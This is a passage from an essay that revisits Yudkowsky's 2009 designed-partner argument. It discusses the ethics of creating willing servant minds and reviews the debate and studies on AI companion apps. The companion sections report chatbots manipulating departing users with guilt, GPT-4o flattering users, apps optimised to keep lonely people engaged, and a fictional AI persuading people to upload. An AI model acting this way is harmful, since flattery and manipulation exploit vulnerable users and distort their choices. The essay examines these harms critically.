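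It is also hard to say whom the design harms. The partner can't complain that she would have been better off without it, because without it she would not exist. If her life is good, she may be glad she was designed. But the same reasoning would also permit a case that worries Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020) in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, in which minds with as strong a moral claim as ours are created already wanting to sacrifice themselves for their makers. Such minds would be tempting to build because they would be useful, and their cheerfulness would make it easy to believe that nothing was wrong.

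Schwitzgebel and Garza propose that any AI deserving the same consideration as a human should have self-respect and the freedom to explore values other than those its makers might impose. They had already argued in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015) that people would probably owe such beings extra duties for having created them. On this view, a cheerful servant who cannot see her life as mattering as much as her owner's is badly designed, however much she enjoys serving.

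Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, also concludes that designing willing servants would violate their autonomy. *What's Wrong with Designing People to Serve?* (2019) allows that such servants might do more good than harm, and might even be autonomous, but argues that anyone who builds them shows an objectionably manipulative attitude.

That last argument exposes a weakness in Petersen's third step. His duplicate shows that a designed person could be as free and happy as one produced by evolution, but not that designing her was innocent, because a designer has motives and evolution does not. Parents who selected an embryo so that their child would never want to leave home would be open to criticism even if the child was perfectly content there.

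Self-respect and freedom would matter even more in a lover than in a nanny. A partner who had both could decide that she didn't want the man who ordered her. Yudkowsky wrote that the verthandi have individual personalities, and that men sometimes reject them and they move on, but he didn't say whether they ever reject men. He also thought that some would be doormats because some men would enjoy that, so their characters depend on what men want and not on what would be good for them. If the designer gave them real freedom to leave, the customer would be paying for something like an introduction, with no guarantee that his partner would stay.

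### People who cannot be uncreated

A few weeks before the story, Yudkowsky had given his reasons for not creating conscious AI. *[SEQ RERUN] Nonsentient Optimizers*, which summarises his post of 27 December 2008, describes a worry that an AI might model people in such detail that the models were people too, trapped inside it. He wanted a way to identify things that were definitely not people, and he hoped the AI itself could be one of them.

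In the follow-up, *Can't Unbirth a Child*, Yudkowsky gives what he considers the strongest reason, that creating a person can't be undone. Suppose someone makes a conscious AI, and it fills the world's computers with trillions of others, each a separate person. They are peaceful and support themselves, but they care passionately about making giant cheesecakes. When they ask for the vote, humans must either oppress trillions of people or let them turn nearly the whole galaxy into cheesecake. Yudkowsky advises never getting into that position, because a mind's makers can always add consciousness later, but they can't simply rewrite a mind that is already conscious.

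The verthandi create the same difficulty. Suppose the men of Mars found a way home after ten years. The commenter TheOtherDave observed that putting everything back would separate people from partners they had been extremely happy with, and would also leave a great many verthandi unhappy. The verthandi's interests would count as much as Helen's. The shutdown rule could remove only the AI, and by then it would have been wrong to remove the verthandi too.

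This objection is stronger against creating billions of partners than against creating one. Couples have children without understanding everything that might follow, and a single companion would change the world no more than a single child would. Yudkowsky wanted people to wait until they understood what they were doing or had a wiser way of deciding, so the objection isn't a permanent ban.

Waiting would also rule out the shortcut Kaj described. A partner built to seem conscious might or might not be, and Schwitzgebel and Garza advise against making anything when it is unclear whether it deserves human-like consideration. Real people may give up things that matter for the sake of a machine that its owner wrongly treats as a person, or the owner may be keeping a person as a slave because he thinks it is a machine.

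### When people say yes

In *Friendship Is Optimal*, a 2012 novella by the pseudonymous writer Iceman, people do agree to live among companions made for them. An AI built to run an online *My Little Pony* game aims to satisfy people's values through friendship and ponies. It can move a person's mind into the game, which destroys the brain, but only with that person's consent. There it creates conscious ponies to suit each new arrival. One reader of "Failed Utopia #4-2" thought the novella was the best attempt yet at putting Fun Theory into practice, and was puzzled by Yudkowsky's distaste for its world.

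Stephen could at least have refused this AI. But it knows people well enough to find whatever will persuade each of them, and as more people leave, life outside gets harder for the rest. Their consent is sincere, but it is less clear that they could have kept refusing. The ponies, like the verthandi, had no say in being made, but neither does any child, so it is fairer to ask whether they could turn down the friends they were made for.

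## Third case: AI companion apps

AI companions are chatbots or characters that people use for friendship, emotional support or romance. They are the closest thing yet to the partners Yudkowsky described in 2009. The Economist's *A new industry of AI companions is emerging* reports that hundreds of companion apps have launched recently, and that one of them, Character.AI, has 20 million monthly users. About one in five American adults has used a chatbot to simulate a romantic partner, according to Psychiatric Times (2026). The same article describes the wedding of Yurina Noguchi, who exchanged vows in western Japan in late 2025 with Klaus, a chatbot version of a video game character, displayed on her phone. The marriage has no legal force, but her wedding planner says he arranges at least one such ceremony a month.

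### How close the apps come to catgirls

Like a catgirl, a companion is fitted to its user, who typically chooses its name, gender, looks and personality. It is available at any hour and usually agreeable. But it has no body and consists of text, a voice or an animated figure on a screen.

A companion app also belongs to a company, whereas nobody in the volcano lair profits from the hours a man spends with his catgirl. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, note that the makers of XiaoIce, a companion with millions of users, explicitly optimised it for engagement. Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, argue that companion apps exploit loneliness and turn intimacy into a commodity. Yudkowsky worried about a partner designed to please her owner, but an app may be designed to keep its user talking, which does not always please him.

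Yudkowsky could stipulate that a catgirl had no mind, but nobody can prove whether today's chatbots are conscious. Most people doubt that they are, but the uncertainty matters to some users. Knox and colleagues quote a Reddit post from about 2022 by a user of the companion app Replika, who knew that the companion was a program. The user still cared what happened to her and worried about what would become of her if they could no longer log in.

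Yudkowsky said that anyone who sympathises with a mindless partner has either deceived themselves or changed what they value. This person doesn't clearly fit either description, because they felt concern while unsure whether the companion had a mind. If it didn't, the emotional dependence was one-sided.

### Where the 2009 post appears in the debate

Yudkowsky's post has played only a small part in arguments about these apps. The forum's list of links to *Interpersonal Entanglement* has 44 entries, about three quarters of them from 2015 or earlier. Only two of the later ones are obviously connected with chatbots: an August 2023 comment on Roman Leventov's post about AI partners, and the November 2025 essay "Varieties of Doom". Even *Reflections on AI Companionship and Rational Vulnerability*, whose author based a companion called Maple partly on catgirl memes, is not on the list.

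"Varieties of Doom" uses volcano lairs and catgirls as shorthand for the future its author thinks LessWrong was hoping for, but its worry about companionship is separate. The first of its seven kinds of AI doom is a world where machines satisfy every human desire better than other people can. Even if the machines were kind and generous, people would feel inferior and might also be alone, since nobody would have a reason to put up with them when better company was available. These machines would be richer company than people, not simpler, so Yudkowsky could object only that there is no person there, as he did to Steppenwolf's ideal catgirl.

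Yudkowsky has said little about companion apps. On Twitter, the computer scientist Andrew Ng complained that hypothetical harms from AI were getting too much attention compared with real ones. Yudkowsky replied that if the near-term harm was huge numbers of young people "dropping out of the human dating market" and the mid-term harm was human extinction, policy should focus on extinction. He evidently still took seriously the withdrawal he had imagined in 2009, but ranked it far below extinction.

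*AI Companion Piece* (Mowshowitz, 2025) quotes Yudkowsky asking why nobody had already built an AI that could talk people out of AI-induced psychosis. Yudkowsky was disputing the idea that defensive AI will always keep ahead of harmful AI, and did not mention romance.

### The argument over chatbot romance

In 2023 Kaj Sotala, who worked for a company that makes coaching chatbots, published a defence of chatbot romance on LessWrong. He accepted that a chatbot was a poor substitute for a good relationship, but thought it could be better than a bad one. Someone who kept ending up with abusive partners might demand better treatment if even a chatbot was kinder. Desperation also tends to make people clingy, so a chatbot that relieved the worst of their loneliness might help them find a human partner. Sotala expected companions to fill a distinct role in people's lives, as pets do, or as characters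 do for novelists who talk to them in their heads.

Roman Leventov (2023), in *AI romantic partners will harm society if they go unregulated*, took the opposite view. He was about 75% confident that AI partners, left unregulated, would damage society on the scale of social media. His main example was a young man who has trouble finding dates, tries an AI girlfriend because his friends say it is fun, and stops looking for anyone else. He breaks up with her after a year, but real women now seem flaky and dull, and he eventually goes back.

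Leventov wanted to stop companies from signing up new users under 30. He would have made exceptions for people whose clinical condition could make them dangerous to a human partner, and for people whose psychotherapist recommended an AI partner. He estimated that if a fifth of men became so attached to AI partners that they never dated women again, the birth rate would fall by 7% to 10%. It would fall by less than a fifth because some of those men would never have had children, and some women would still have children.

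This calculation depends on the one-fifth figure, which was a supposition. When asked what share of people in AI relationships would be unable to combine them with human ones, Leventov guessed between 20% and 80%, which is close to saying he didn't know. Sotala also pointed out that having children doesn't require romance, and said he knew at least two pairs of people who had become parents together as friends.

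Yudkowsky was not trying to protect birth rates. A society of friends raising children together, each in love with a chatbot, could keep its population steady and still have lost what he cared about. One commenter under Leventov's post came closer to the 2009 argument, calling complex relationship games a rich source of fun. The commenter feared that using technology to fix every frustration would lead to something like Spiegelman's monsters, strands of RNA that grew shorter in a test tube because they only had to copy themselves, but was not sure that any particular regulation would help.

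Many of the replies concerned liberty. One commenter had known since about age 16 what sort of family they wanted, and objected to a rule that would hinder their plans for 14 years. Another said that taking away people's freedom to choose whom or what they talk to does great harm, even when they choose badly. This commenter proposed a trial that would bar one group from using AI partners and let another use them freely, and thought it might cost $2 million. Leventov answered that companies should have to prove their products safe, as drug makers do. The two proposals are compatible, since a regulator could require the trial and make the companies pay for it.

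Others wrote on behalf of lonely people. One asked why frustrated young men should suffer for the good of society, and what they would get in return. Leventov thought those who really suffered needed psychotherapy, and a commenter compared this to offering homeless people therapy instead of homes. Another noted that about 20% of American teenagers have depression, so an exception for depressed people would let in many of the most vulnerable users. Leventov admitted he was not ready to defend a ban for that group.

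In one exchange, someone argued that human relationships should be challenging, because an AI partner would never push its user to improve. Another person replied that they didn't want to improve: "I want to feel good all the time with minimal effort." Yudkowsky's argument gives this person no reason to change their mind, because it starts from values they say they don't have.

### Will the better companions win?

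Much of the disagreement is about companies. Even some people who disliked Leventov's age limit were willing to regulate businesses that manipulate their customers. Sotala had argued that good companions would beat manipulative ones because a chatbot is easy to replace. People stay on Facebook because their friends are there, but a chatbot is just as useful if nobody else has it.

Mowshowitz made a similar argument in 2025. He thought companions could encourage their users to make friends and go outside, and that many people would choose such a product if it had a good reputation. The writer Byrne Hobart replied that users would leave it for "the one who loves them just the way they are". Mowshowitz agreed that some would. He also thought a companion's memory of past conversations could make it harder to leave, though not as hard as leaving a social network.

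Sotala had become more pessimistic by then. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had briefly flattered its users to a ridiculous degree, and thousands of them had loved it. He still thought Facebook was a poor comparison, because many people who use Facebook too much know that it is bad for them. Users of a flattering chatbot might sincerely believe it was good for them, in which case its bad reputation among other people would do little to deter them. This seems to seriously weaken the hope that the market will solve the problem, since customers can punish a bad product only if they recognise it as bad.

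California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI when users could be misled, and requires operators to have a procedure for suicidal users. It also adds protections for minors, including reminders to take breaks and measures against sexually explicit material. New York's law, in force since November 2025, also covers suicide risk and disclosure. Neither law limits how agreeable a companion can be to an adult.

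### Can people just say no?

Yudkowsky had already answered arguments like "anyone who dislikes AI companions can decline to use them" in two earlier Fun Theory posts from December 2008. In "Harmful Options" he argued that an extra choice can leave people worse off even if they never take it. People who choose from a long menu may think more about what they gave up, and resisting temptation takes effort. He imagined a devil who makes someone miserable just by following them around and offering them things they always refuse. Some people will also accept a bad offer because of a predictable mistake.

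"Devil's Offers" is about choices that are hard to reverse. Yudkowsky thought it dangerous to live in a world where one failure of will, at any time in your life, could leave you permanently addicted or with a badly edited brain. Living there would take constant self-control, which would not be much fun. He doubted that a superintelligence would be helping people if it offered them huge temptations they would never have met on their own.

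Some of the psychology behind "Harmful Options" has not held up well. A 2016 replication by 23 laboratories, with more than 2,000 participants, tested whether self-control runs down with use and found an effect close to zero. A 2010 review of 50 experiments found that having more options made almost no difference on average, although the effect varied considerably between studies. The point about predictable mistakes does not depend on either theory. It also fits Leventov's young man, who accepts an offer when he is lonely and inexperienced and finds that it has changed what he wants.

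But companion apps are a much milder temptation than the ones in "Devil's Offers". People cancel subscriptions, and Leventov's young man did leave for a while. The two posts also describe how a good designer would arrange the world, which doesn't settle what a government may forbid. They do provide grounds for criticizing a company that sends notifications to a lonely 19-year-old, even though he can always ignore the notifications.

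### What the studies found

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports a four-week randomised trial with 981 people, run by researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers split participants into nine groups, which differed in how they used ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and what they discussed with it (personal matters, impersonal matters or whatever they liked). Those who discussed personal matters ended up slightly lonelier than those who talked freely, but tended to be less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The voice versions at first seemed better than text for loneliness and dependence, but this advantage shrank among heavy users.

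The trial's best-known result is that people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so lonely people may have talked to the chatbot more. Because every group had a chatbot, the trial can't show whether people would have been better off without one. The chatbot was also ChatGPT, which is a general assistant, not a character built for romance.

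Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues came closer to answering that question in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025). In one experiment, talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person did, and more than watching YouTube videos. In another week-long experiment, the companion kept reducing loneliness. Feeling heard seemed to explain much of the benefit. Because participants were randomly assigned, this is good evidence that a companion can relieve loneliness for a while. It does not show what happens after a year, or whether users still call their friends.

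De Freitas and colleagues also found that AI companions often manipulate users who say goodbye. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), they collected 1,200 real goodbyes from six popular apps. In roughly four in ten, the companion used a tactic such as guilt or a hint that the user was about to miss something. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, these tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. A company that measured only engagement would count this as a success, even though people stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment.

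Knox and colleagues suggest how features like this might do lasting harm. For each harmful trait, they describe possible causes, such as commercial incentives, and possible effects. One is that relationships with companions have no natural end. Replika users have reported guilt about "abandoning" a companion by deleting their account, and some companions respond by saying they are hurt or afraid. Companions also tend to make users feel protective of them, and can show anxious attachment. A company can also shut down a companion that somebody loves.

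Knox and colleagues offer these causal chains as hypotheses to test. They count something as a harm only if people end up worse off than they would have been with no companion or with a better-designed one. The second comparison is useful because it recognizes that companions could be improved. Children were upset when their Tamagotchis, the digital pets of the 1990s, died of neglect, but some Tamagotchis grew up, found a partner and left home. A companion app could also have a happy ending, but the company that makes it would lose a customer.

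### Replacing people or adding to them?

*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (404 Media, November 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. This is a correlation, and causation could run in either direction. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if everyone without one had used AI as a companion, at least three quarters of companion users had such a friendship. Most had therefore not replaced all their friends, though they may have been seeing them less.

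Surveys of particular groups are similarly mixed. Leventov cites Replika's figure that 42% of its users were married or in a relationship. In a 2025 survey of American teenagers by Common Sense Media, a charity that reviews media for families, 52% used AI companions at least a few times a month, but Mowshowitz points out that only 8% used them for romance or flirting. He also corrects a more alarming claim, that a third of teenage users preferred companions to people for serious conversations. The survey had asked whether they had ever chosen a companion over a person for such a conversation.

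Adults who use chatbots for romance may be more at risk of withdrawing from other people. *The Aftermath of Intimacy in Artificially Intelligent Relationships* cites a 2025 survey by Willoughby and colleagues of American adults who had used AI to simulate a romantic partner. Of these, 21% said they preferred talking to AI over a real person, and 42% found AI easier to talk to. Some may have felt that way before they used an app. Still, Yudkowsky's prediction is about the people who prefer AI, and we would learn more by following them for several years than from another average over all users.

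### What loneliness scores leave out

None of these loneliness scores measures the loss that Yudkowsky described. Loneliness is the distress people feel when they have less connection than they want. A man who gave up on other people and was perfectly happy with his companion might score zero, but he is the person Yudkowsky was worried about. The psychologist Paul Bloom argued in the *New Yorker* in 2025 that loneliness is useful because it pushes people to repair their relationships and find new ones. If a companion relieves someone's loneliness and they do neither, a lower score could be a bad sign.

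A better test would look at whether people remain tied to one another. Researchers could ask both members of a couple, or two close friends, to rate their mood every evening, and estimate how much one person's mood changes when the other's changes by a point. They could then give randomly chosen pairs access to a companion app and see whether that link weakened. They would have to allow for shared events, since a cancelled holiday upsets both people even if neither is responding to the other's mood. They should also record how much time people spend together, whether anyone relies on them for help, and whether they stay when a relationship becomes difficult.

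Pat Pataranutaporn, who co-authored the MIT trial, argued on a podcast from the Ryan Institute on Complexity that chatbots that never push back are dangerous. Researchers could test this too, by randomly assigning people a companion that always agrees or one that sometimes objects, then observing how they handle a disagreement with a friend. They could also follow the participants for several years to see who forms new relationships and whose existing ones last.

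Even a well-run trial of this kind would miss the effect on people who never used an app, who would have fewer potential partners. To detect this, researchers would have to introduce companion apps in some towns or universities before others and compare whole communities, including people who chose not to use them.
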